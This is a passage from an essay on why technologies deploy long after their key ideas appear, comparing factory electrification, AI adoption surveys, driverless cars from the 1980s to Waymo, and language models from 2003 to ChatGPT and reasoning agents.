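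To explain a delay, it helps to estimate what one improvement would have achieved at a particular date if everything else had stayed the same. In 1999, switching to the solvers of 2019 would have solved 41 more problems, while switching to a 2019 computer would have solved 27 more. But the newer solvers would have helped more only because the 1999 computer was already fast enough to run them. On a machine from the 1970s, they would probably have solved almost nothing.

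Deployment adds a threshold if customers will buy a solver only when it can finish a certain number of the 200 problems. The next table uses the averages from the experiment to show what would have met that threshold.

| Problems a customer needs solved | What would have been enough |
|---|---|
| 75 | Either the new computer or the new solvers |
| 90 | The new solvers, even on the old computer |
| 150 | Only the new solvers on the new computer |

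A customer who needs 75 can buy once the first improvement arrives, but one who needs 150 has to wait for the last, as in the latest-date model. Even if both accept that hardware was responsible for 45 per cent of the progress, they can't work out from that figure when they could buy.

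## What firms and users must add

A chip maker can buy a faster SAT solver and still save nothing until its engineers change how they check designs. The best-known delay of this kind followed the arrival of electric motors in American factories. The economic historian Paul David (1990) reports that motors provided less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach half. When the economist Robert Solow complained in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, David replied that people in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos.

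### Electric motors in factories

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned line shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these to shorter shafts and then down to the machines. Devine (1983) describes the drawbacks in *From Shafts to Wires*. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever the order of the work. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were running, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

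From about 1883, the first factory owners to buy electric motors put them where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way in 1895. Other owners tried group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. Unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor, became the most common system only around the 1920s. Electricity's share of factory power rose from 25 per cent in 1909 to 53 per cent in 1919 and 78 per cent in 1929.

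Saving fuel was a minor benefit. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of production, so the saving was less than 1 per cent of that cost. Unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to meet the peak demand of its own machine.

The larger gain came from rearranging the factory. Without shafts overhead, owners could place machines in the order of the work, run cranes anywhere and let daylight in through the roof. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 or 30 per cent with the same machines, floor space and workers. These manufacturers had chosen to convert, so they probably gained more than a typical factory would have.

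The national productivity figures improved much later. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, calculate that American manufacturing output grew less than 1 per cent a year faster than its inputs of labour and capital for about three decades, then more than 5 per cent a year faster from 1919 to 1929. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a common cause.

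Electricity was not the only possible cause of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70 per cent higher than ten years before. That gave every manufacturer a reason to use labour more carefully. Ford's assembly line also spread in the same decade. David and Wright attribute the surge to electrification and higher wages together, and their evidence does not show how large it would have been with only one.

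### What the factories were missing

The factories were partly waiting for equipment. In 1901 most machine tools still came with pulleys for a belt and nowhere to attach a motor. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 per cent of their models for motors, and a textbook of 1928 still described built-in motors as a trend. Electricity was also slow to get cheaper. *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that its real price fell only 1.3 per cent a year from 1892 to 1902, but 10 per cent a year from 1912 to 1920.

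Some engineers understood the possibilities long before this. H. C. Spaulding recommended group drive in 1891, and a speaker at an engineers' meeting in 1895 predicted that small electric cranes would transform the handling of materials. But most owners did not know how to apply such ideas to their own buildings. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers and designing the installation for free. Devine explains that converting to unit drive did not raise productivity automatically, so power companies had to sell engineering advice along with electricity.

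Besides equipment and understanding, a third cause of delay was that old factories still worked. David and Wright attribute much of the slow adoption before the 1920s to this. The made-up costs below illustrate why owners kept these factories.

| Choice | Running cost per unit | Cost of new building and equipment per unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old steam factory | $90 | $0 | $90 |
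| Build a new steam factory | $90 | $20 | $110 |
| Build an electric factory | $75 | $25 | $100 |

Anyone who needs a new factory should build an electric one, but an owner who already has a steam factory should keep it, because the money spent on it is gone either way. In such an industry, adoption depends on how quickly old factories wear out and how fast demand grows, even after everyone knows the new method is better.

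A factory layout is a complement because the user has to add it, and an insight because it consists of knowing how to use motors profitably. In the latest-date model, understanding and complements have separate dates, but here one discovery could have made both dates earlier. Such an insight also spreads more slowly than a training method. Any laboratory could copy residual connections from the paper that introduced them, but every manufacturer had to work out a layout for its own products and site. A history of AI limited to researchers' discoveries will therefore leave out some of the understanding that deployment required.

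### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) turned David's story into a model in *The Productivity J-Curve*. Firms that adopt a major new technology also spend heavily on training, new procedures and new business models. Statisticians count little of this spending as investment, so they first underestimate productivity growth and later overestimate it.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. For two years, ten of them redesign the work and train their colleagues, and output falls to 90. Official productivity falls by 10 per cent, although the firm has also produced valuable new procedures. In the third year everyone returns to production and output rises to 112. Official productivity is then 12 per cent above its starting level. But the firm put 20 worker-years into the change, and if a normal return on that investment is 4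 units a year, the real improvement is only 8 per cent. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting level, in the shape of a J.

The three economists estimated the hidden investment from share prices. If investors value firms with a lot of software at far more than the software cost, the difference may represent trained staff and better procedures. After including such assets, they estimated that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent above the official level. But share prices also reflect market power and optimism, so the method can count the value of a monopoly as good organisation. Most of the effect came from ordinary software, and the data end too early to show much about AI.

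Kristina McElheran and three colleagues, including Brynjolfsson, looked for the same pattern among American manufacturers in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025). They used Census Bureau surveys covering 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Manufacturers that adopted AI accumulated more half-finished goods, and their productivity and profits fell at first. Older businesses suffered most, and about a third of their loss came from giving up structured management practices, such as monitoring production targets. Manufacturers that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others.

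The size of the initial loss is very uncertain. A simple comparison showed productivity falling by 1.3 percentage points. When McElheran and her colleagues corrected for the kinds of firms that choose to adopt AI, the estimate grew to about 60 points. This kind of correction relies on firms whose decision depended on some outside influence, and those firms may be unusual. The later gains apply only to businesses that survived, so anyone deciding whether to adopt should expect a worse average result.

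The J-curve can be used to excuse any technology that has not yet produced gains, because a useless technology also brings costs without gains. The main way to distinguish a slow technology from a useless one is to check whether early adopters eventually overtake the others, as they did in this study.

### How many firms use AI

Between 17 and 20 per cent of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis put the share at 22 per cent, using Census data for July. In the spring of 2026, the share was 39.7 per cent in the information sector but about 14 per cent in retail, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

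Older Census figures are not comparable with these. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". It now asks about any business function, including marketing and bookkeeping (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Economic Innovation Group, a policy research organisation, puts AI use at 10 per cent of firms in September under the old wording and 17.3 per cent in November under the new one. Most of that increase must come from the change in wording.

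Other surveys produce much higher numbers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses an extra set of Census questions and weights each firm by its number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of individuals. Economists in four countries questioned executives at about 6,000 firms for *Firm Data on AI*, which @IT covered in *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). Goldman Sachs surveyed graduates of its training programme for small-business owners, as The Tribune reported in *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

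| Americans surveyed | What counted as use | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | AI in any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| The same firms, weighted by employees | AI in any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Individuals | Generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Executives | Any AI technology in their firm | Winter 2025–26 | 78% |
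| Graduates of the Goldman Sachs programme | Any AI in their business | August 2026 | 86% |

Most American firms are tiny, and large firms use AI more, so weighting by employees nearly doubles the first figure. Employees also use chatbots without telling their managers. The Goldman Sachs sample consists of owners who signed up for business training and are presumably keener than average to try new tools. Of these figures, the Census figure best shows how many firms have deployed AI, because the bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses of every kind.

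Even that figure doesn't show how much a firm uses AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 per cent of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, and 66 per cent used it only to help workers with their tasks. In the Goldman Sachs survey, only 18 per cent of the users had fully integrated AI into their main operations. Many of the rest have added AI to their old ways of working, much as the mill in Taftville put a new motor on its old shafts.

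Price does not seem to stop small firms from using AI more. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026), 73 per cent of the AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey paid nothing or less than $100 a month. In a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation and Ipsos, reported in MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, 47 per cent of small-business workers cited privacy or security as an obstacle, 41 per cent a lack of skills, and 41 per cent uncertainty about how AI applies to their business. The last two are missing understanding on the customer's side. But low spending could also mean that owners tried the free tools and saw no reason to buy better ones.

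The trend has been hard to interpret. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, written after the Census release of November 2025, describes falling use at the largest firms and cites several private surveys also showing a plateau. The rise from 18 to 22 per cent over the next eight months suggests the plateau was brief. Firms have become better at predicting their use of AI. In 2023, according to TechInformed, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 per cent. In late 2025 just over 20 per cent expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent did.

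David's work gives a reason not to expect large national gains at this stage. Let d be the share of production that uses a new technology, d′ the speed at which that share is rising, and s the fraction of costs it saves. If costs start at 1, average cost is 1 − s × d, and productivity grows at the rate

s × d′ / (1 − s × d)

On the usual S-shaped adoption curve, d′ is highest when half of production has switched. Productivity growth peaks somewhat later because the denominator keeps shrinking. American factories passed the halfway mark shortly before the surge of the 1920s. David warns that such numerical matches may be coincidence, and that the path of electrification cannot predict that of computers. The Census share is also a poor measure of d, because it counts a firm that uses a chatbot for its advertisements the same as one that has rebuilt its operations.

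### Gains so far

In *Firm Data on AI*, 89 per cent of executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years. The average effect on sales per employee was 0.29 per cent. Executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the following three years, though 60 per cent expected no gain. They used AI for about an hour and a half a week.

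McKinsey, which advises firms on AI, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Profits may be lagging while firms adjust to the technology, a pattern known as a J-curve, or the agents may not be worth their cost. These figures come from managers' answers rather than company accounts, and few managers can say what profits would have been without AI.

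Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found a similar gap in software, where records of the work are available. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

A simple calculation shows how both figures can be true. Suppose that coding takes a share c of the work behind a release, AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. Releases then rise by 30 per cent if

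1 / (1 − c + c/2.8) = 1.3

which gives a c of about 0.36. The other 64 per cent would be deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and dealing with customers. On these assumptions, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56 per cent. Developers would have to speed up or drop the other steps to gain more, much as factory owners had to remove the shafts. The calculation treats all the extra activity as useful, and some of it may be code that nobody needed.

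### Vision tasks that are not worth automating

For many jobs, installing an AI system costs more than it saves. Maja Svanberg and four colleagues measured this for computer vision in *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024). Their example is a bakery whose staff check by eye that ingredients are fresh. A camera and a trained network could do this, but the check takes only about 6 per cent of a baker's time. With five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year, the most the bakery could save is

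5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year

That is far less than the cost of developing and maintaining the system. The bakery might not save even this much, because the time saved is less than a third of one job and is spread over five people. The owner would have to reorganise the shifts to turn that time into savings.

Svanberg and her colleagues estimated the accuracy each vision task requires, the cost of a system that reaches it, and the wages that system would replace. They concluded that American firms could profitably automate only 23 per cent of the vision tasks that AI could technically do, measured by wages. Being profitable to automate is a stricter condition than having affordable computing, because the cost also includes engineers' time, data collection and maintenance.

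These costs are largely fixed, so large customers can recover them more easily. If a system cost a hypothetical $60,000 a year, a company would need at least 21 bakers to break even. A supplier that sold one system to a thousand bakeries could spread the development cost and serve small ones too. If the $60,000 cost halved every year, the five-baker bakery would break even after just over two years. Svanberg and her colleagues calculated that at that rate of decline, half of the vision tasks would be worth automating by 2026, but some still would not be by 2042.

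The 23 per cent figure is probably out of date, because the study assumed that a firm would have to adapt a vision model to each task with its own labelled pictures. Many general-purpose models now accept a photograph and a written question, which removes much of that expense. The bakery would still have to buy and mount the camera, and decide what to do with an ingredient when the model's answer is uncertain.

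### Slow organisations and fast tools

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (not the Kapoor of the lithography study), computer scientists at Princeton, expect these obstacles to keep the spread of AI slow. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between better methods, the products that developers build with them, and adoption by users. They use examples such as electrification to argue that people, firms and institutions can change only so fast, so the economic effects of AI will take decades even if methods improve quickly.

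OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. This growth seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, but they argue that the number of users is the wrong measure. In an August 2024 survey, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. If it saved a quarter of the time in those hours, productivity would rise by less than 1 per cent. The survey also showed that people adopted generative AI faster than they had adopted personal computers, but a computer cost thousands of dollars and a chatbot was free.

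This answer works less well for coding tools, which professionals use for hours a day and pay for. Anthropic released Claude Code to the public in May 2025 and said six months later that its annualized sales had reached $1 billion. Programmers already had most of the complements. Their work was digital, automatic tests could catch many of a model's mistakes, and version control let them undo any change. In Adner and Kapoor's terms, the tools' performance as used was close to their performance as developed.

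Some people expect AI to supply its own complements in other occupations as well. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted an AI system that would join a company like a new remote employee, using the same software and messaging as its colleagues. Firms would then need to reorganise much less, and might skip the laborious work of fitting earlier models into their procedures. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI agent can help with the reorganisation by writing the program that connects two databases or drafting instructions for the staff.

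How much AI agents can help depends on which complements are missing. Agents can already write connecting software, and they should get better at it. They will have more trouble with procedures that employees know but have never written down, because a firm has to let an agent take part in the work before the agent can learn them. Other complements depend on someone's consent. A hospital has to decide who is responsible when a model misses a tumour, a regulator has to approve a driverless car, and a manager may have to give up a department.

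## Driverless cars and language models compared

Driverless cars need a regulator's approval, but for most of their history none was ready for approval. A van steered itself along a German motorway in 1987, yet the public could not hail a car with nobody at the wheel until 2020. Language models built from neural networks became a serious research subject in 2003 and reached a mass market with ChatGPT in 2022. Both came to rely on neural networks, cheaper chips and large collections of data, and they differ most in how much harm a mistake does.

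### Vans that steered themselves

In *The development of machine vision for road vehicles in the last decade*, Ernst Dickmanns (2002) reports that a van from the group he led at the Bundeswehr University in Munich drove more than 20 kilometres on an empty stretch of Autobahn in 1987, at up to 96 kilometres an hour, the fastest its engine allowed. To find the edges of lane markings, the program predicted where they would appear next from a model of the road's curve and the van's motion, so it had to process only small parts of each picture.

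At Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, Dean Pomerleau tried a neural network at about the same time. *ALVINN* describes a network that took in a picture of 30 by 32 pixels and readings from a laser range finder, and chose one of 45 steering directions. It had about 37,000 connections, roughly half as many as LeCun's digit reader. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 artificial pictures of roads because photographing real roads in every condition was too difficult. Training took half an hour, whereas his colleagues had spent many months tuning a conventional program to drive about as well.

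The first version of ALVINN drove at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wood in sunny weather. At a fork, it could swing back and forth between the two roads. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) reports that by 1990 ALVINN could learn a new road in under five minutes by watching a person drive, and had reached 20 miles an hour.

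In July 1995 Pomerleau and a student, Todd Jochem, rode across the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 2,797 of 2,849 miles, or 98.2 per cent. They worked the accelerator and brakes themselves. *Back to the Future* (Crowe, 2015) includes Jochem's recollections of the trip. The equipment cost less than $20,000 and included one computer about as powerful as an ordinary desktop with a 486 chip. The steering program was no longer a neural network. Pomerleau thought ALVINN had reached its limits in training speed and performance, so he had replaced it with RALPH, which estimated the road's curve and the van's position in the lane directly from the picture.

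Dickmanns's group followed in November with a drive of more than 1,600 kilometres from Munich to Odense in Denmark. Its car, a Mercedes called VaMP, controlled its speed as well as its steering and covered about 95 per cent of the distance without help. The group's page *Long distance drive VaMP 1995* gives the longest uninterrupted stretch as about 160 kilometres. The car also made more than 400 lane changes, but it could not detect traffic behind it, so the safety driver had to decide when to make them.

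### What 98 per cent leaves out

Measured by the distance between failures, the problem was further from solved in 1995 than these percentages suggest. VaMP lost track of the road or traffic about every 9 kilometres on average and recovered by itself more than half the time, so a person had to act perhaps every 20 kilometres. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), human drivers in the cities where Waymo, Google's sister company, runs its robotaxis have 3.77 crashes with injuries per million miles, which is one every 427,000 kilometres.

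VaMP therefore needed help about 20,000 times as often as human drivers injure somebody. Most of its failures would have been harmless, but if one in twenty would have hurt someone, VaMP driving alone would still have injured people about a thousand times as often as human drivers do. The true gap was probably wider, since people have fewer crashes per kilometre on motorways than in cities.

A later experiment also shows that a high percentage of autonomous driving does not mean a car can drive unsupervised. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues at Nvidia trained a convolutional network on about 72 hours of driving. The network had about 27 million connections, 700 times as many as ALVINN. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car drove itself about 98 per cent of the time. Nvidia counted six seconds of human driving for every intervention,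 so 98 per cent meant one intervention every five minutes. Its roads were harder than the motorways of 1995, but both cars needed a person ready to take over at any time.

The technique researchers had published by 1995 was lane following with a driver watching, and companies deployed it quickly. Pomerleau and Jochem founded a firm that sold a version of RALPH that warned commercial drivers when they drifted out of their lane. Dickmanns lists a similar system for Freightliner trucks from 2000. Misses are acceptable in a warning system because the driver is still responsible.

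In 1995, nobody had published a method for driving without supervision. The main conclusion of the Odense drive was that the next system should be able to detect its own errors at every level, from finding edges to deciding what to do. Without that ability, a car can't tell when it needs help, so somebody has to watch it constantly. Measuring the delay in driverless taxis from 1995 is therefore a mistake, or at least makes the hardware explanation look stronger than it should.

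Dickmanns attributed much of the difficulty to hardware. He estimated that handling colour, texture and several camera angles in real time would take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, which he did not expect before about 2010. In the early 1990s, researchers in his field could not recognise pedestrians or traffic signs in real time, and faster chips would have helped. But in his 2002 survey he also wrote that neural networks for finding roads "seem to have disappeared". Neural networks later became the standard way to recognise pedestrians, so a team given the chips of 2010 would still have lacked the best method for using them.

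### From desert races to robotaxis

In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could cross about 140 miles of desert by itself. The best vehicle travelled less than eight miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's entry, Stanley, won the $2 million prize. Chips improved roughly twofold in those 19 months, and the courses differed, but most of the change must have come from better software and more practice. Stanley used its lasers to identify smooth ground nearby, then learned to recognize similar ground with its camera, which had a longer range. In 2007 Carnegie Mellon's Boss won the third race, which ran through mock city streets with moving traffic but no pedestrians.

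Five of the six vehicles that finished in 2007 carried a new spinning lidar from Velodyne. A lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their echoes. Velodyne's sensor had 64 beams and cost around $75,000. Waymo said in 2017 that it had cut the price of such a sensor by 90 per cent, and by 2025 the Chinese manufacturer Hesai was selling a simpler one for about $200.

That fall in price matters more for private cars than for taxis. If a robotaxi gives 18 rides a day for five years, a $75,000 sensor adds about $2.30 to the cost of each ride. Early services gave far fewer rides and their cars carried several sensors, so the cost per ride was much higher, but it would not have stopped a company with Google's money.

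Maps were also missing in 1995. Civilian satellite positioning was too inaccurate to locate a lane, because the US military deliberately degraded the signal until 2000, and Jochem recalls that there were no maps to use it with. Google's project, which started in 2009, had people drive each street first and record its lanes, kerbs and traffic lights. A car can then match what its lidar detects against the map and work out its position to within centimetres. These maps are slow to copy, because a company has to make new ones for every city.

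Driverless cars became better at perception through the methods that had won the ImageNet contest. Waymo told The Verge in 2018 that work with Google's deep-learning researchers had cut its pedestrian-detection errors a hundredfold within months. Waymo chose that figure, and an improvement over software a few years old is weak evidence of how good the result was. Still, the improvement suggests that the sensors had been supplying more information than the earlier programs could use.

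### Proof of safety and permits

The next difficulty was showing that the car was safe. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND worked out how far it would have to drive in *Driving to Safety* (2016). If deaths occur at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below r, the company needs that chance to be at most 5 per cent, so

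n = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so n is about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Injuries are much more common, so by the same formula a car needs only 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that it has fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

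Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in parts of Phoenix in October 2020, before it had reached the larger figure. It had driven some 20 million miles on public roads, most of them with a safety driver, and relied on simulation, closed-course tests and the study of near misses for the rest of its evidence. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. El Español reports that they had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers on the same streets, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo compiled these figures itself. They do not meet the RAND standard for deaths, which assumes none, because Waymo cars have been in a few fatal crashes, including two in 2025 in which another vehicle ran into them.

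Arizona required little paperwork, so the permit did not hold up driverless service in Phoenix. California did not allow Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco until August 2023, almost three years after the Phoenix service opened. In October 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024.

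Waymo has grown quickly since then. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cites a Semafor report that it had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and wanted 8,000 by the end of the year. In September it operated in 15 cities and gave more than half a million paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*. The article adds that expansion also requires remote operators, chargers and depot staff. California alone accounted for 1,528,823 rides that month. Fares also have to cover the cost of miles driven without a passenger, which made up nearly half the cars' miles there, as Hubbard (2026) calculates in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

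In Phoenix, the last requirement to be met was probably a car reliable enough to drive unsupervised, which depended mostly on method and testing. Google had sent a blind man, Steve Mahan, on a ride through Austin alone in 2015, so sensors and computers good enough for one trip existed five years before the public service. This evidence is at most suggestive, because a single ride on a chosen route shows almost nothing about reliability over a million rides, and both sensors and computers had improved a good deal by 2020. Nobody has published a test of the 2020 software on the 2015 hardware, which would show how much the hardware improvements mattered. In San Francisco, the permit formally came last, but the regulator was waiting for the same evidence of reliability.

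### From counting words to GPT-3

A language model predicts the next word. For decades, the best ones did this by counting how often words followed one another. A program that had often seen "the cat is" followed by "walking" would predict "walking" there, but this taught it nothing about dogs. In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003), Yoshua Bengio and three colleagues gave every word a list of numbers that a neural network adjusted during training. Words used in similar ways ended up with similar lists, so what the network learned about cats also applied to dogs.

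Bengio's network predicted words better than the best counting method, but training it on 14 million words of news took three weeks on 40 processors. In 2007 Google built a counting model from two trillion words of web text. Bengio's network, at the speed it was trained, would have taken more than 1,600 years to go through that text once. Hardware was clearly missing, and meanwhile counting models kept improving because they could already use text from the web.

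Method was missing too. Bengio's network saw only the last few words, and the networks that later carried information over longer distances had to read one word after another. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, published the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. Each token gets three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The network computes

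attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) × V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ scores how relevant every token is to every other, softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and each token then receives a weighted average of the values. During training no token has to wait for the result of the one before it, so a graphics chip can process a whole passage at once.

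Google was using BERT, a transformer, in its search engine by October 2019, so the first important deployment came just over two years after the transformer was introduced. Google already had the users, the text and the computers.

GPT-3 followed in 2020. OpenAI trained it with about 3 × 10^23 operations, more than 10,000 times as many as the largest model in the 2017 paper. Outsiders estimated the cost at around $5 million. The type of chip it was trained on had been on sale since 2017, and much of the text came from Common Crawl, which was older still. Several companies could have paid for such a model two years earlier, but they had no good reason to think it would be worth the money until the scaling laws came out in January 2020.

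### The months before ChatGPT

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, though customers had to join a waiting list until November 2021. Programmers and marketing firms built products on it, and GitHub's coding assistant, which used a related model, went on general sale in June 2022. Language models were in commercial use before ChatGPT, but few members of the public had tried one.

One reason was that GPT-3 continued text instead of answering. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might reply with a list of similar requests, because such lists are common on the web. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described a remedy in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Contractors wrote about 13,000 model answers, which the team used for ordinary training. They also ranked several answers to each of some 33,000 requests. From these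 rankings the team trained a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r, by minimising

−log σ(r_better − r_worse)

If the answer the contractor chose scores 2 points more than the other, the reward model gives that choice a probability of σ(2), or 88 per cent. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

The contractors preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Even for the 175-billion-parameter version, the extra training took less than 2 per cent of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. Most of the two-year wait after GPT-3 was for researchers to make the method work on a very large model and find out how much it helped. Chips and dataset size cannot explain the delay, and OpenAI and DeepMind had already used the same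 principle in 2017 to teach simulated robots.

These models were on sale by early 2022. ChatGPT, released on 30 November, used a closely related model. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. ChatGPT differed in that OpenAI had also trained it on conversations, put it in a chat window and made it free to use. The table compares ChatGPT with three earlier products.

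| Product | Available from | Training to be helpful | Chat window | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | No | No | Small trial credit |
| OpenAI's instruction-trained models | Early 2022 | Instructions | No | Small trial credit |
| Meta's BlenderBot 3 | August 2022 | Conversation | Yes | Yes, in the US |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | Instructions and conversation | Yes | Yes |

BlenderBot 3 is the most useful comparison. It was a free chatbot that also had 175 billion parameters, but people mostly remember it for repeating conspiracy theories and insulting Meta's chief executive. A free chat interface was therefore not enough for success, and OpenAI's earlier models show that instruction training alone was not enough either. ChatGPT's success seems to have required both, although nobody has offered the public the same model with and without each feature, and BlenderBot differed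 from ChatGPT in many other ways.

ChatGPT had a million users in five days. OpenAI had called it a research preview and did not expect so many, so the last missing requirement was partly knowing that ordinary people would want it. If OpenAI had known this, it could perhaps have released something similar nine months earlier. Google had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021, but kept it from the general public because it worried about false or offensive answers.

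### Reasoning models and agents

OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. Researchers had known since early 2022 that models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps, but they lacked a way to train a model to do this well. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published such a method in January 2025. DeepSeek gave its model problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for correct answers and for keeping to a required format. The model's score on a mathematics contest for American school pupils rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

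DeepSeek later reported that this reasoning training cost about $294,000, compared with more than $5 million for the underlying model. The low cost suggests that an insight had been missing. But the same kind of training brought a smaller model to only 47 per cent, while learning from the large model's written solutions brought it to 73 per cent. The method might also have failed on the models of 2021, because they would rarely have found a correct answer to reinforce.

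Language-model agents, like the driverless car VaMP, must complete many steps without a serious failure. If each step succeeds with probability q and any failure ruins the task, a task of n steps succeeds with probability q^n. At 95 per cent a step, a 50-step task succeeds 8 per cent of the time; at 99.9 per cent, it succeeds 95 per cent of the time. AutoGPT, a program that let a language model plan and carry out tasks autonomously, became famous in the spring of 2023 but usually strayed from its task after a few steps. Useful coding agents arrived two years later, after better models and training on realistic tasks had made each step more reliable. Automatic tests also let coding agents detect a mistake and try again, which a car cannot do at a junction.

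### The dates side by side

The table gives a rough date for each requirement in two deployments: a taxi without a driver and a chatbot for the general public.

| Requirement | Driverless taxi | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of the technique | 1987–1989 | 2003 |
| Computing | About 2010–2015 | About 2018 |
| Data | Recorded by test cars from 2009 | Web text by about 2008; ratings of answers, 2021–2022 |
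| Other parts | 64-beam lidar, 2007 | None |
| Method | Learned perception after 2012; reliable driving, 2015–2020 | Transformer, 2017; evidence on scale, 2020; instruction training, 2022 |
| Complements | Maps city by city from 2009; Californian permit, 2023 | Web browsers and phones, already in place |
| Deployment | October 2020 | November 2022 |
| Probably met last | Reliability without a driver | Training for instructions and dialogue |

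The dates when enough computing became available are the least certain, because better methods reduced the amount each task needed. A chatbot of 2022 quality needs much less computing with the methods of 2026, so the hardware for it existed earlier than the table suggests. The hardware for driverless cars may have arrived later than the table suggests. Waymo's first robotaxis carried powerful server chips and had little computing to spare, which by Sandberg's test suggests that hardware was the last requirement to be met.

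On this reading, method came last in both cases but had to meet very different standards. ChatGPT often invented facts and references in 2022, and people used it anyway because they could ignore a bad answer. No city would have allowed a driverless taxi that made mistakes at a hundredth of that rate. In the affordability condition, V is what a customer would pay, which is negative for a dangerous product.

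### Memory chips and electric power

Companies that know how to build a useful model can still lack the means to serve it. Memory has become one of the scarcest parts. A transformer stores the keys and values of the whole conversation so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. In Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, this takes about 0.33 megabytes per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens fills 33 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Users served in one batch can share the model's weights, but not their stored keys and values. Agents that read long documents and work for hours need even more memory.

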